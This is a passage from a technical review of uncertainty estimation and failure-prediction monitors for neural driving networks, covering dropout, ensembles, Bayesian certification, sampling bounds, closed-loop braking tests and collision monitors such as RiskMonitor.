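BatchEnsemble needed as many operations as the full ensemble and was no better than a single network at recognising the unfamiliar pictures. Its members share weights and differ only in how they scale them, which may leave them too alike.

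Packing worked well here, but less well on a smaller network. With ResNet-18 and a harder set of photographs, the deep ensemble beat the packed one in both accuracy (78.2% to 76.4%) and AUROC (82.4% to 79.8%). Laurent and colleagues suggest that the network was too small to divide. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, over 40 times as many as DAVE-2, so packing probably suits large planners better than lane-keeping networks. Laurent and colleagues also found that running times fell less than the operation counts, because GPUs handle grouped layers inefficiently.

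These results are for photographs. Xiong and colleagues cite a 2025 study that trained lightweight ensembles to forecast the paths of road users. The study measured the accuracy and likelihood of the forecasts, which doesn't show whether the ensembles can warn of a collision.

### Estimators that need one pass

Last-layer Laplace approximation treats only the final layer's weights as uncertain. It fits a normal distribution around their trained values, using the curvature of the loss to set its width. For a linear last layer trained on squared error, the variance due to the weights is

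h(x)ᵀ Σ h(x), with Σ = (HᵀH/σ² + λI)⁻¹

Here h(x) is the list of features entering the last layer, H holds those features for all the training images, σ² is the noise variance and λ is the strength of the prior. Engineers compute Σ once after training. In the original DAVE-2, h(x) has only ten entries, so the score adds almost no computation to an ordinary pass. The variance shrinks as similar training examples accumulate, as a measure of epistemic uncertainty should. But the method treats the features as certain, so a snowy road that produces the same features as a familiar sunny one gets the same low score.

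Evidential regression trains the network to output four numbers: a predicted value and three parameters, ν, α and β, that describe its uncertainty. (This α has nothing to do with the width factor above.) The formulas are

aleatoric = β / (α − 1)

epistemic = β / (ν(α − 1))

The method's weakness is that the training data don't determine how the total variance splits into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. For a given α, the fit to the data depends on ν and β only through β(1 + 1/ν), which equals 2 both when ν = 1 and β = 1 and when ν = 1/9 and β = 0.2. These two settings fit the data equally well and give the same total variance, but epistemic uncertainty makes up half of the total in the first and 90% in the second. An extra penalty in the training loss has to determine the split, so the epistemic score depends partly on how engineers design that penalty.

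Distillation trains a single network to imitate an ensemble. Wen and colleagues trace the idea to work from 2006 on compressing large ensembles into smaller, faster models. To warn of failures, the new network has to reproduce the members' disagreement as well as their average prediction. Distillation saves nothing in training, because the ensemble has to be trained first. The new network also learns the disagreement only on the images used for distillation. If those are all sunny, its uncertainty score in snow may not match how much the ensemble would have disagreed.

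RiskMonitor, by Xiong and colleagues, predicts collisions more directly, using four small networks attached to a trained planner. The networks take the planner's internal features for the car and the surrounding traffic, and output the probability that the planned path leads to a collision. The planner runs once and needs no retraining, but RiskMonitor needs training examples of plans that would collide, which dropout and ensembles don't need.

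## Bayesian steering networks with statistical guarantees

Grewal and colleagues apparently measured uncertainty in networks that weren't driving the car, whereas two earlier studies from the University of Oxford measured it in the driving network. The first, from 2018, tested how well the uncertainty separates safe moments from unsafe ones. The second, presented at the robotics conference ICRA in 2020, used the uncertainty score to brake the car and gave an error margin for each probability it reported.

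### Safe and unsafe moments in the 2018 study

Michelmore and colleagues built two versions of PilotNet in 2018. One outputs a steering angle, and its uncertainty score is the variance over 128 dropout passes. The other treats steering as a classification task. It divides the range from −25 to +25 degrees into 200 intervals and gives each a probability. If p_t(c) is the probability of interval c on pass t, and p̄(c) is its average over T passes, this network offers three scores:

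variation ratio = 1 − (share of passes that favour the most popular interval)

predictive entropy = −Σ_c p̄(c) log p̄(c)

mutual information = predictive entropy + (1/T) Σ_t Σ_c p_t(c) log p_t(c)

The last term subtracts the average entropy of the individual passes. For a choice between left and right, if every pass gives each side 50%, the predictive entropy is 0.69, its maximum for two options, but the mutual information is zero. If half the passes give left 100% and the other half give right 100%, the average is still 50% each and the predictive entropy is still 0.69, but the mutual information is also 0.69. Mutual information therefore measures only the disagreement between passes, which is the epistemic part of the uncertainty.

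The team labelled 200 test images by hand. On each image, they drew a straight line from the car at the predicted steering angle, as long as the distance the car would travel in about three seconds, and labelled the angle unsafe if the line left the road. Variance separated safe from unsafe angles with an AUROC of 0.64, not much better than guessing, while mutual information reached 0.77. The two scores came from different networks, so the networks may account for part of the gap.

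Mutual information was also the best predictor of actual crashes. Three seconds before a crash, a threshold on it caught 73% of crashes, with false alarms at 28% of normal moments. That false-alarm rate corresponds roughly to a confidence level of 0.72, whereas the lowest level Grewal and colleagues tried was 0.95. The team also chose the threshold using the same data they used to evaluate it.

In the first five crashes, the score first crossed the threshold between 3.5 and 7.5 seconds before impact. This looks like generous warning, but it's weak evidence. With a 28% false-alarm rate, seven independent checks, one per second, would give at least one alarm 90% of the time even if no crash were coming. (Neighbouring frames aren't independent, so the real figure is probably lower.)

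### Letting the uncertainty score stop the car

In the ICRA study, Michelmore and colleagues switched to the CARLA simulator and compared Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field variational inference and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the last layers of a modified PilotNet. All the training images showed clear weather at noon. The paper defines two probabilities.

Probabilistic safety is the chance that a run stays safe up to a chosen horizon H:

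P(the car is in the safe set at every step from 0 to H)

The safe set might be all positions between the edges of a lane. The probability covers everything that varies between simulated runs, such as traffic and weather.

Decision confidence concerns a single image x. If u(x) is the command the car will carry out and f_w(x) is the command from a network with weights w, it is

P(|f_w(x) − u(x)| ≤ r), with w drawn from the posterior

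Decision confidence is the share of the posterior's networks that would steer within a distance r of the chosen command. It falls when the networks' commands are widely spread or form two separate groups. If half the networks steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, a car that follows the most likely command has a decision confidence of about 0.5.

In the collision test, the car started 40 metres from a stationary vehicle. The team first let it drive without warnings, to see how the uncertainty changed on the approach, and then set three rules:

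- Below a confidence of 0.6, the car brakes and asks a person to take over.
- Between 0.6 and 0.7, it slows down and alerts the operator.
- At 0.7 or above, it slows down only if mutual information exceeds 0.45.

They preferred setting thresholds this way to using separate recordings, because the images a car encounters depend on its own earlier decisions. Another controller's recordings may show situations this one would rarely get into. The same objection applies to the 2024 lane-keeping comparison.

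With variational inference, the rules raised probabilistic safety in unfamiliar conditions from 0.00 to 0.90, each with a margin of 0.05. The car had hit the obstacle in essentially every run, and now avoided it in about nine in ten. In the conditions it was trained for, its safety was 1.00 and it never stopped to ask for help.

This is better evidence than scoring the alarm afterwards, because the alarm acted during the run and the collision didn't happen. But it comes from a single scenario, and the team had watched the car approach that kind of obstacle before choosing the thresholds. The car nearly always crashed in one of the two reported conditions and drove safely in the other. An alarm that detected only unfamiliar conditions would pass both tests. To rule this out, the team would have needed to test the alarm in an unfamiliar scene that the car could handle.

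### The roundabout

The other scenario tested how safely each network drove without an alarm. The car started about 10 metres before a roundabout and had to take the first exit without crossing the safety boundaries. CARLA's built-in autopilot supplied the training runs.

Across all weather conditions, variational inference had an estimated safety of 0.91 and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo 0.77. Dropout was the only method with a perfect score in the training conditions. Its overall score was 0.87 without rain and 0.58 with rain included. The paper lists changes of location and sensor noise as things the framework can test, but it breaks down its results only by weather.

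Hamiltonian Monte Carlo makes the fewest assumptions about the posterior, but networks trained with it drove worse than those trained with variational inference. The team attributed this to their wide variance, which took more runs outside the boundaries. A more faithful posterior therefore doesn't necessarily improve driving. The team also thought that the dropout network would probably regain its perfect score if retrained in all weathers, and they proposed using low safety estimates to decide where to collect more data. They didn't test either idea.

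### How many samples a margin of 0.05 takes

Both probabilities are averages of yes-or-no outcomes, so the same bound covers both. For probabilistic safety, the outcome is whether a sampled simulation run stays safe. For decision confidence, it is whether the command from a sampled set of weights lies within r of the chosen command.

Let Z_1 to Z_n be the outcomes, each 0 or 1 with true mean η, and let η̂ be their average. For any s > 0, Markov's inequality gives

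P(η̂ − η ≥ e) ≤ exp(−s·n·e) · E[exp(s Σ(Z_i − η))]

If the samples are independent, the expectation is a product of n factors, and each factor is at most exp(s²/8). The right-hand side is then at most exp(n·s²/8 − s·n·e), which is smallest at s = 4e, where it equals exp(−2ne²). Errors in the other direction have the same bound, so

P(|η̂ − η| > e) ≤ 2·exp(−2ne²)

To keep this probability at or below a, it's enough to take

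n > ln(2/a) / (2e²)

With e and a both at 0.05, this is 3.689/0.005, or 738 samples. The table shows the margin for other sample sizes at the same a. The last column is scaled from the speed in the 2018 study, in which a desktop computer ran 128 passes per frame at about six frames a second.

| Samples | Margin of error | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.24 | 0.04 s |
| 128 | 0.12 | 0.17 s |
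| 738 | 0.05 | 0.96 s |
| 18,445 | 0.01 | 24 s |

The 128 passes that ran in real time therefore give a margin of 0.12, which is wider than the gap between the warning thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7. A frame with a true confidence of 0.71 could be estimated as 0.59, and the car would brake instead of driving on. Faster hardware would allow more passes in the same time, as would repeating only the last layers, which the ICRA design allows. Simulated runs have no real-time deadline, so 738 passes is a modest number.

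The bound is also conservative, because it has to hold for every possible η. When the true value is close to 0 or 1, the same data give a much tighter bound. If 738 independent runs are all safe, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.4% rather than 5%, which still allows one failure in 250 roundabouts.

A guarantee for each frame still allows many misses over a whole drive. If the estimate may miss its margin on 5% of frames, a one-minute drive at six frames a second could contain 18 such frames on average. Dividing a by 360 makes all 360 estimates hold together with 95% probability, but it raises the requirement to 1,915 samples per frame.

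### What the margin leaves out

The bound limits the error from drawing too few samples. It says nothing about whether the distribution behind the samples is right.

For decision confidence, that distribution is the network's own approximate posterior. If every dropout pass makes the same mistake, as an ensemble might with the line of tar described earlier, the estimate is 1.00 with an arbitrarily small error margin, even though the car leaves the road. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can have the same problem, because in the ICRA study its posterior is a finite set of stored samples, which may cover the true posterior poorly.

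Probabilistic safety is measured over the simulator's distribution of conditions, so dropout's result on the roundabout depends heavily on how often it rained. Its safety was 0.87 without rain and 0.58 with rain included, so at least a third of the runs must have been rainy, even if every rainy run failed. If it had rained in only a tenth of the runs and all of those had failed, the same network would have scored 0.78. Both 0.58 and 0.78 could carry a correct margin of 0.05, because each describes a different mix of weather. The margin also doesn't account for errors in the simulator's images or physics.

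An average over runs can also hide a rare but reliable failure. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) points out that guarantees from sampled runs limit the rate of violations over a distribution and need not cover the worst case. (Conformal prediction uses observed errors instead of a posterior, but it makes its own assumption about how new data relate to old.)

### Certifying the whole posterior

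Later work replaces the statistical estimate with a proof. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) introduced a method that calculates a lower bound on the probability that a network drawn from the posterior gives a safe output for every input in a small region, such as all slightly altered versions of one image. It works as follows:

1. Draw a set of weights from the posterior and put an interval around each weight, which together form a box.
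2. Push the box and the input region through the network with interval arithmetic. A weight between 0.4 and 0.6 times an input between 1 and 2, for example, gives a product between 0.4 and 1.2.
3. If the final output range is entirely safe, every network in the box is safe, so add the box's posterior probability to the total.
4. Repeat with boxes that don't overlap.

Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023) explain in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* that their bounds hold with certainty for the whole posterior, whereas sampling bounds like those in the ICRA study hold only with a chosen probability. The bounds also cover the worst input in the region. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the team divided the possible encounters into 1.8 million regions and certified 74% as safe and 21% as unsafe. But each network had only four inputs and one hidden layer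 of 125 units.

Camera images are much harder to certify. The same team trained a Bayesian network to distinguish two kinds of German traffic sign. With ordinary training it reached 98% accuracy, but they couldn't certify any images. A training method that favours certifiable networks cut accuracy to 72% but let them certify 53.8% of 250 images against changes of at most 2/255 per pixel. They also certified that this network stays uncertain about 398 of 400 images of random noise and eight of ten nonsense signs. Certifying uncertainty is closer to what a failure alarm needs, though a network with 72% accuracy on two classes may be uncertain about many other images too.

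Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, explain part of the difficulty. For a single weight, the interval within three standard deviations of the mean holds 99.7% of the probability. A box of 1,000 such intervals, one for each weight, holds only about 7%, and a box for DAVE-2's 250,000 weights would hold around 10⁻²⁹⁴. Intervals of 4.7 standard deviations either side would raise this to about half, but wider intervals also widen the computed output range until the safety check fails.

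Batten and colleagues instead enlarge each box step by step while it still passes the check. For a handwritten-digit network with one hidden layer of 128 units, this raised the average certified probability from 26% to 58%. With two hidden layers of 1,024 units, the certified probability was 0% for every method they tried. They also corrected an error in the 2020 method's published code.

Most of their digit networks had posteriors with standard deviations of about 0.00001, so the networks drawn from them hardly differ and would give a failure alarm almost no disagreement to detect. *Certified Uncertainty Propagation in One-Shot Federated Bayesian Models via Posterior Event Transport* (Mohammadi, Badiei and colleagues, 2026) fixed the standard deviation at the same value by hand and still used small images and networks with one or two hidden layers of 64 to 128 units.

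To certify an entire run, *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021) works backwards from a goal region and computes a lower bound on the probability of reaching it without entering an unsafe state. Here the Bayesian network predicts how the vehicle moves, and an ordinary network controls it. For a simple car steering between triangular obstacles, the bound was 0.79, although all 100 simulated runs succeeded. Training the controller to raise the bound increased it to 0.86. *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) also uses such bounds to choose the vehicle's actions.

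The method divides the vehicle's possible states into cells, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. With ten intervals per variable, this car's three variables give 1,000 cells, whereas the ICRA network's small grey images have 3,072 pixels. For a robot car with 23 variables, the team certified only one step ahead.

Even an exact certificate would depend on the quality of the posterior. Wicker and colleagues acknowledge that if approximate inference gives a poor posterior, the certified probability of safety may not match the true probability.

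## Cases where uncertainty and failure come apart

The uncertainty score and the outcome of a drive can combine in four ways, and the alarm is wrong in two of them, either as a false alarm or as a missed failure. The table gives an example of each. "Uncertain" means the score exceeds the alarm threshold.

| Score | Outcome | Example | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Correct | On a sunny straight, all the predictions follow the lane. | Rightly silent |
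| Uncertain | Incorrect | Snow hides the edge of the road, the predictions scatter and the car runs off. | Correct warning |
| Uncertain | Correct | Tree shadows scatter the predictions, but their mean still follows the lane. | False alarm |
| Certain | Incorrect | At roadworks, all the predictions follow the old lane markings into a barrier. | Missed failure |

Changing the threshold can't remove both kinds of mistake. Lowering it catches few confident errors unless it is set extremely low. If the score at the roadworks equals the median of the nominal windows, catching that failure requires a threshold that half the nominal windows exceed. With one-second windows, the alarm would go off every two seconds on average in ordinary sunshine.

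### Searching for both kinds of mistake

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Uncertainty Quantification-Based Misbehavior Predictors for Autonomous Driving Systems*, deliberately generated cases of harmless uncertainty and confident error. They used what their abstract calls a "generic algorithm", presumably a slip for "genetic algorithm". A genetic algorithm scores a set of candidates with a fitness function, keeps the best, mixes and randomly alters them, and repeats. The abstract doesn't give the fitness function. For harmless uncertainty, a simple one would be

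fitness = u(x) − λ · |ŷ(x) − y|

where u(x) is the uncertainty score for image x, ŷ(x) is the predicted steering, y is the correct steering and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Reversing both signs would make the search look for confident errors instead.

The team tested Monte Carlo dropout networks with three settings in seven simulations with various environments. The alarms performed well on the original test cases, but cases where the network was uncertain yet correct lowered F3 by 18 points. The abstract reports a significant loss of performance on the generated cases overall, without a separate figure for cases where the network was confident but wrong.

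An 18-point drop is large for F3, which gives false alarms little weight. Suppose an alarm catches 95 of 100 failures and has an F3 of 0.90, which means about 61 false alarms. For F3 to fall to 0.72 with the same recall, false alarms have to rise to about 324, which lowers precision from 61% to 23%.

The size of the drop also depends on how many generated cases the experimenters add to the test, since adding more would lower F3 further. It also matters whether the images are realistic. A search that rewards high uncertainty could produce images that no camera would record, and an engineer would want a high uncertainty score on those. The abstract doesn't cover either point.

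Grewal and colleagues concluded that uncertainty methods predict many failures "with a low or zero false alarm rate in anomalous conditions". The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the false positives in the 2024 experiment probably came only from sunny laps. If so, the team never counted cases of high uncertainty without a failure in snow or fog. Wu and colleagues tested a weakness that would not show up in such a count.

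### From a wrong command to a failure

"Incorrect" can mean that the steering command is wrong or that the car fails, and a wrong command doesn't always cause a failure. For the car in the first section, travelling at 30 mph with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres, a steering error of 5° that lasts a single frame changes its heading by about 0.8°. Even if no later command corrected the heading, the car would take about five seconds to drift one metre. The network receives about 150 new images in that time, and any of them can prompt a correction.

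Small errors are dangerous when they persist in one direction. A steering error of 1° to the left on every frame makes the car drift about 2.3 metres in two seconds, while an error that alternates between 1° left and 1° right makes it drift about 4 centimetres. The average absolute error is 1° in both cases, because the absolute value discards the direction. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) similarly argues that mean squared error is a poor guide to performance on the road because it doesn't show how individual errors lead to a failure.

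The hand labels that Michelmore and colleagues used in 2018 don't account for later steering corrections, because each label extends the steering angle in a straight line for about three seconds. Their separate test against actual crashes includes the effect of these corrections.

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, measured how often large steering error and failure do not coincide. They generated random scenarios in the PreScan simulator, varying the roads, weather and traffic. For each scenario, they calculated a network's average steering error on prepared images in open loop, then let the network drive. They counted an average error of 2.5° or more as large, and a drift of about one metre or more from the lane centre as unsafe. They later extended the study from two networks to three. The table gives the combined results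 for all the networks in each study.

| Study | Small error, safe | Small error, unsafe | Large error, safe | Large error, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, 50 scenarios | 13 | 39 | 0 | 48 |
| 2021, 90 scenarios | 44 | 150 | 2 | 74 |

In the 2021 study, 224 runs were unsafe. An alarm triggered when the exact average error exceeded 2.5° would have caught 74 of them (33%). An uncertainty score is at best an estimate of the error, so even a perfect score would have missed the rest at that threshold. In one scenario, the error was below 1° on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre.

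The results give almost no evidence that a car can tolerate a large average error. Both safe runs with large errors were borderline, and the team found that the cars stayed within the limit only because the road was short. Harmless steering errors are therefore more likely to be brief or to cancel out than to last a whole run.

The 2.5° limit may exaggerate the number of unsafe runs with small errors. Ul Haq and colleagues calculated it as the error that takes a car at 30 km/h one metre off centre in 2.7 seconds. That is correct for a constant error in the car's heading. But if the front wheels are off by a constant angle, the heading error keeps growing, and with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres, a wheel-angle error of about 0.6° is enough to take the car that far off centre in the same time. Some of the errors counted as small may therefore have been large enough to take the car out of its lane.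 Ul Haq and colleagues report that halving the limit changes the counts but not their conclusion that open-loop testing is too optimistic.

They also looked for conditions, such as road type or weather, in which the two kinds of test agree. They ran more than 700 scenarios in all. No rule predicted agreement with more than 71% accuracy, and the rules differed between networks.

### Errors just before a failure

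In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) repeated the 2019 study and disputed its main explanation. They had two objections to how it measured steering error.

First, the steering angles treated as correct came from the simulator's autopilot, which has full knowledge of the road and stays in its lane. As a network that steers poorly drifts from the autopilot's path, its camera records different images, and the autopilot's angles are no longer correct for those images.

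The other objection is that averaging over the whole scenario can hide a large error just before the failure. Suppose a one-minute run has a steering error of 10° in the three seconds before the car leaves the road and 0.5° the rest of the time. The average is just under 1°, so the run counts as a failure with a small error.

The replication team therefore calculated the steering error only over the images just before each failure. For each image, they used the steering angle of the most similar image in the labelled training set as the correct answer. They tested a simulated car and a small radio-controlled one. With these changes, failures and large steering errors rarely occurred without each other. Errors also accumulated in most of the image sequences that led to a failure.

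The matching may be unreliable when the car is halfway off the road, because the training set may contain no similar image, and the steering angle paired with the nearest one may not bring the car back. Still, the objection to whole-run averages is convincing, and the result is encouraging for failure prediction because it suggests that the network's commands are usually wrong in the seconds before a failure. An alarm could detect these errors if its score rises with them.

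Variance can stay low when the predictions are wrong, because they can share an error. Grewal and colleagues used the highest score in each window, which doesn't add up small deviations. A car that drifts slowly while its predictions agree might set off the alarm only once it is near the edge of the road and the images have become unfamiliar.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

In a 2025 survey cited by Xiong and colleagues, Ferreira and colleagues argue that monitors should be judged on how well they detect incorrect predictions. Detecting distribution shift isn't enough, because some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones are dangerous.

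A wrong steering command may do no harm, so the most direct test of an alarm for a whole car is whether it predicts that the car will leave the road or hit something. Xiong and colleagues similarly grade their monitors for planners on whether they detect plans that lead to a collision.

A monitor may raise fewer false alarms if it learns which new conditions are harmless. Stocco (2021) describes a framework that keeps retraining a failure predictor while the car is in use, on data chosen from records of how the car behaved. If the car has driven safely through drizzle many times, the predictor can learn to treat drizzle as normal. But if the car got through a few laps in fog by luck, retraining could suppress the alarm in conditions that later cause a crash. Retraining on harmless conditions also doesn't help the monitor catch confident errors, which never raised its score.

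A monitor can instead forecast the failure itself. Ahmed, Schmoeller da Roza and Mata (2025) trained a network to predict how far a car will deviate from its lane, using sequences of sensor and control data. They used a deep ensemble to estimate the forecast's uncertainty. Because the network predicts the car's position, it can flag a slow drift even if each steering error is tiny. A confident forecast of a large deviation would also be a reason to brake, but it would not trigger an alarm based only on uncertainty. However, such a monitor has to learn from examples of deviation, and its forecast may also be wrong on unfamiliar roads.

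Grading by outcome has its own drawback, because a run without a failure may still have come close to one. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) presents Foresee, a tool that looks for near misses in CARLA simulations and then tests slightly altered versions of each one. It found 38% more failures than an existing failure predictor and was 1.42 times as fast. Small changes must therefore have turned many near misses into failures. An alarm that sounds as the car passes 10 centimetres from a barrier is usually counted as false, though a tester would want to know about it. Recording the smallest distance to an obstacle or the road edge would separate such alarms from those on an easy road.

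### How common the mistakes are

A search like the one by Wu and colleagues can find cases where high uncertainty is harmless, and a few are enough to refute the claim that a high score always means danger. It can't measure how often such cases occur, because it keeps only the candidates for which the alarm is wrong.

Let q be the share of safe windows in real driving that resemble the generated cases, f₁ the false-alarm rate in those windows and f₀ the rate in all other safe windows. The overall rate is

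f = (1 − q) · f₀ + q · f₁

Suppose f₀ is 1% and f₁ is 80%. If one safe window in 10,000 resembles the generated cases, f is still about 1%, which means one false alarm every 99 seconds. If one in 20 does, f is about 5%, or one false alarm every 20 seconds. The search could give the same result in both cases, although a driver would never notice the problem in the first and would probably switch the alarm off in the second.

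The important figure for confident errors is their share of all failures. In the lane-keeping experiment, the five-member ensemble missed 11% of failures in moderate weather, but the share in a real fleet could be much higher or lower. To measure it, testers would have to sample drives from the conditions the car will meet. This takes much more simulation than a targeted search, because most sampled drives would end without a failure.

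## Comparisons on systems that drive in traffic

The lane-keeping tests used empty tracks, where a car was safe if it stayed in its lane. In traffic, safety also depends on where other road users go. The planner also outputs a path instead of a steering angle, and its sampled paths may differ only because the car has several good options.

Suppose a van blocks the lane ahead of a car travelling at 30 mph. Half of the planner's sampled three-second paths slow down behind the van and end 20 metres from the car's starting point. The other half pass the van and end 40 metres from the starting point. The endpoints have a variance of 100 square metres, although every path is safe. If all the paths instead run into a cyclist whom the planner failed to detect, the variance can be close to zero.

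Speed also distorts the score. Samples that differ by 5% in speed end about 2 metres apart at 30 mph but only 20 centimetres apart at 3 mph, so an empty fast road can get a higher score than a crowded junction.

### Path variance and collision checks

Xiong and colleagues compared uncertainty scores with their learned collision monitor, RiskMonitor. They tested on 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded city drives. They counted a plan as a collision if another road user came within one metre of the car's planned position during the next three seconds. By this rule, 8.1% of UniAD's plans and 7.7% of VAD's were collisions.

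These percentages are much higher than the planners' actual collision rates. By VAD's own measure, it collides in only about 0.35% of samples at three seconds, so most of its positive samples are probably close passes. The label also ignores UniAD's last step, which adjusts its path to avoid obstacles. UniAD forecasts motion only for vehicles it is tracking, so the team excluded the 1,369 samples, out of 6,019, in which it tracked none.

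For dropout, the team used a rate of 10% and ran UniAD's planning head four times. The score is the sum of the forward and sideways variances of the four endpoints. Running it ten times gave almost the same result.

The ensembles had five members. UniAD's members differed in both forecasting and planning, but VAD's differed only in planning, so they all made the same forecasts of other road users. The team computed four scores from each ensemble. One is the endpoint variance again, and the other three include the surrounding traffic:

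- the average probability of a collision, computed from each member's plan and the paths it predicts for others
- a cautious estimate of clearance, which is the members' average smallest gap to another road user minus the standard deviation of that gap
- a vote, meaning the share of members whose own plan comes within a metre of their own forecasts

The clearance score combines disagreement with danger. With a standard deviation of 1 metre, an average gap of 10 metres gives a cautious estimate of 9 metres, while an average gap of 1.5 metres gives one of half a metre. Variance alone doesn't distinguish these cases because it ignores the average gap.

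| Score, in per cent | UniAD, AUROC | UniAD, average precision | VAD, AUROC | VAD, average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, endpoint variance | 64.0 | 11.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Ensemble, endpoint variance | 59.9 | 10.7 | 62.7 | 12.7 |
| Ensemble, collision probability | 75.4 | 16.8 | 70.9 | 18.6 |
| Ensemble, cautious clearance | 78.0 | 17.1 | 74.8 | 20.6 |
| Ensemble, vote of the collision rule | 81.5 | 42.7 | 70.0 | 30.4 |
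| Collision rule on one planner | 78.6 | 36.6 | 71.6 | 37.9 |
| RiskMonitor-T | 82.4 | 36.0 | 85.1 | 40.2 |
| RiskMonitor-G | 90.3 | 61.8 | 90.7 | 51.0 |

Random guessing would have an average precision of about 8%, so endpoint variance is only slightly better. The deep ensemble's 81.5% in the paper's main comparison comes from the vote, and mostly from the collision rule, which reaches 78.6% when applied to a single copy of UniAD. On VAD, voting did worse on both measures than applying the rule to a single copy.

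RiskMonitor-T uses the planner's internal features for the car and the surrounding traffic. RiskMonitor-G also uses the relative positions of the planned path and each road user's predicted path. Adding those positions raised average precision on UniAD from 36% to 62%. The gain over every ensemble score is statistically significant on both planners. The confidence intervals treat each scene as one unit because neighbouring frames resemble each other.

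A tester who wanted to catch half of UniAD's colliding plans would get 87 false alarms in every 100 with dropout, 41 with the ensemble vote and 37 with RiskMonitor-G, the learned monitor. At that level of recall, the vote nearly matches RiskMonitor-G on UniAD, but on VAD 79 of every 100 alarms from the vote would be false, compared with 53 from RiskMonitor-G.

The experiment doesn't rule out that other uncertainty scores could predict failures better. Neither dropout nor the ensembles varied the perception modules, and ensemble members with separately trained perception modules might disagree about a half-hidden cyclist. The test drives also resemble the training drives, but the usual argument for epistemic uncertainty is that it rises on unfamiliar roads.

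### How often the learned monitor is wrong

Even RiskMonitor-G would raise false alarms often enough to tire a user. The evaluation treated consecutive alarms as one event, which was false if no colliding plan occurred during it or in the next three seconds. At one false alarm every two minutes, the monitor detected 34% to 54% of the collision episodes, depending on which of four planners it was attached to. At one every 30 seconds, it detected 71% to 84%.

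One false alarm every two minutes is close to the rate at the 0.99 confidence level in the lane-keeping tests. The four planners entered a new episode every 26 to 45 seconds, which shows how broad the one-metre label is. Xiong and colleagues note that their 50 minutes of test driving is too short to measure a rate as low as one false alarm an hour.

A monitor can also miss collisions with objects that the planner fails to detect. These make up 10.6% of UniAD's collisions, or about 40 samples. With its threshold set to give false alarms on 10% of safe samples, RiskMonitor-G caught about seven of the 40, compared with 79% of the collisions with objects that UniAD had detected. On VAD, it caught 75% of the collisions with undetected objects. The difference between the planners may arise because UniAD passes only tracked objects to its later modules.

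### Letting the monitor brake

The team then ran UniAD in NeuroNCAP, the simulator that puts another vehicle on a collision course. They recorded 28,025 planning steps, half of them with colliding plans. Dropout had an AUROC of 50.4%, about the same as guessing, compared with 87.2% for RiskMonitor-G and 79.8% for the collision rule. The team didn't test the ensembles in this simulator.

In a separate set of 1,000 runs per setting, the car braked to a stop as soon as a monitor's score crossed its threshold, and stayed stopped. The monitors' training data did not include the test scenes. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision.

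| Other vehicle | No monitor | Collision rule | RiskMonitor-T | RiskMonitor-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 36.6% | 1.4% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Approaching head-on | 85.2% | 81.6% | 43.6% | 55.6% |
| From the side | 70.0% | 16.8% | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Average | 63.9% | 33.3% | 26.5% | 23.7% |

The hand-written rule alone achieves about three quarters of the reduction from 63.9% to 23.7%. The learned monitors' clearest advantage is in the head-on scenarios, where the rule hardly helps.

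Every scenario is an emergency, so the test doesn't penalise needless braking. At the team's thresholds, RiskMonitor-G gave false alarms on 6% to 20% of safe steps in the validation scenes. A run has 11 or 12 steps on average. If each step had an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, about 70% of runs would include at least one even without any danger. Successive steps resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower. A car that braked at the start of every run might also have avoided many of these collisions. Comparing the monitors with such a car would show how much their timing contributed. Xiong and colleagues call the braking policy a proof of concept and do not claim it is ready for real roads.

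This experiment did not use dropout or ensemble scores to control the brakes, so the best closed-loop evidence for braking in response to uncertainty is still the Oxford test with a single stationary vehicle.

### Uncertainty over driving directions

Some planners score a fixed list of paths and choose the best one, and those scores give another way to measure uncertainty. *Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) uses a planner called Hydra-MDP, which scores 8,192 paths. The entropy of the scores, the obvious measure, depends on how many similar paths the list contains. For example, forty nearly identical paths straight ahead, all with equal scores, have an entropy of ln 40, or 3.7, even though the car would drive almost the same way on any of them.

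Their measure, Cluster Entropy, avoids this by grouping the paths. It takes a sample of 100 paths and assigns each to one of five directions, from sharp left to sharp right. If q_a is the share of the total score in direction a, then

H = −Σ_a q_a log q_a

The forty straight paths now have an entropy of zero. The maximum is ln 5, or 1.61, when all five directions score equally, and the team set the alarm threshold at half of that, about 0.8. This works fairly well for the van example, since two equally good directions give ln 2, or 0.69, and no alarm. Three equally good directions give 1.10, which triggers an alarm even if all three are safe. Waiting and driving on in the same direction fall into one group, so the measure does not register uncertainty between them.

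The team tested four entropy and divergence measures on recorded drives, counting a frame as a failure if its plan scored zero on the benchmark. Cluster Entropy did best, detecting 62.8% of failures. Its accuracy was 73.6%, below the 84.4% that never raising an alarm would achieve. That works out to false alarms on about 24% of the safe frames, with roughly one alarm in three correct. Plain entropy over the 100 paths, without grouping them by direction, detected 61.7%, so the grouping added little. The comparison did not include dropout or a deep ensemble.

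These figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The accuracy for never raising an alarm implies that 15.6% of frames score zero. A frame can score zero only if the plan causes a collision or leaves the drivable area. The reported averages for those two parts of the score are 98.4% and 97.8%, which allow at most 3.8% of frames to fail. An average score of 90.3 would also be impossible, because if 15.6% of frames scored zero and the rest scored the maximum of 100, the average would be 84.4.

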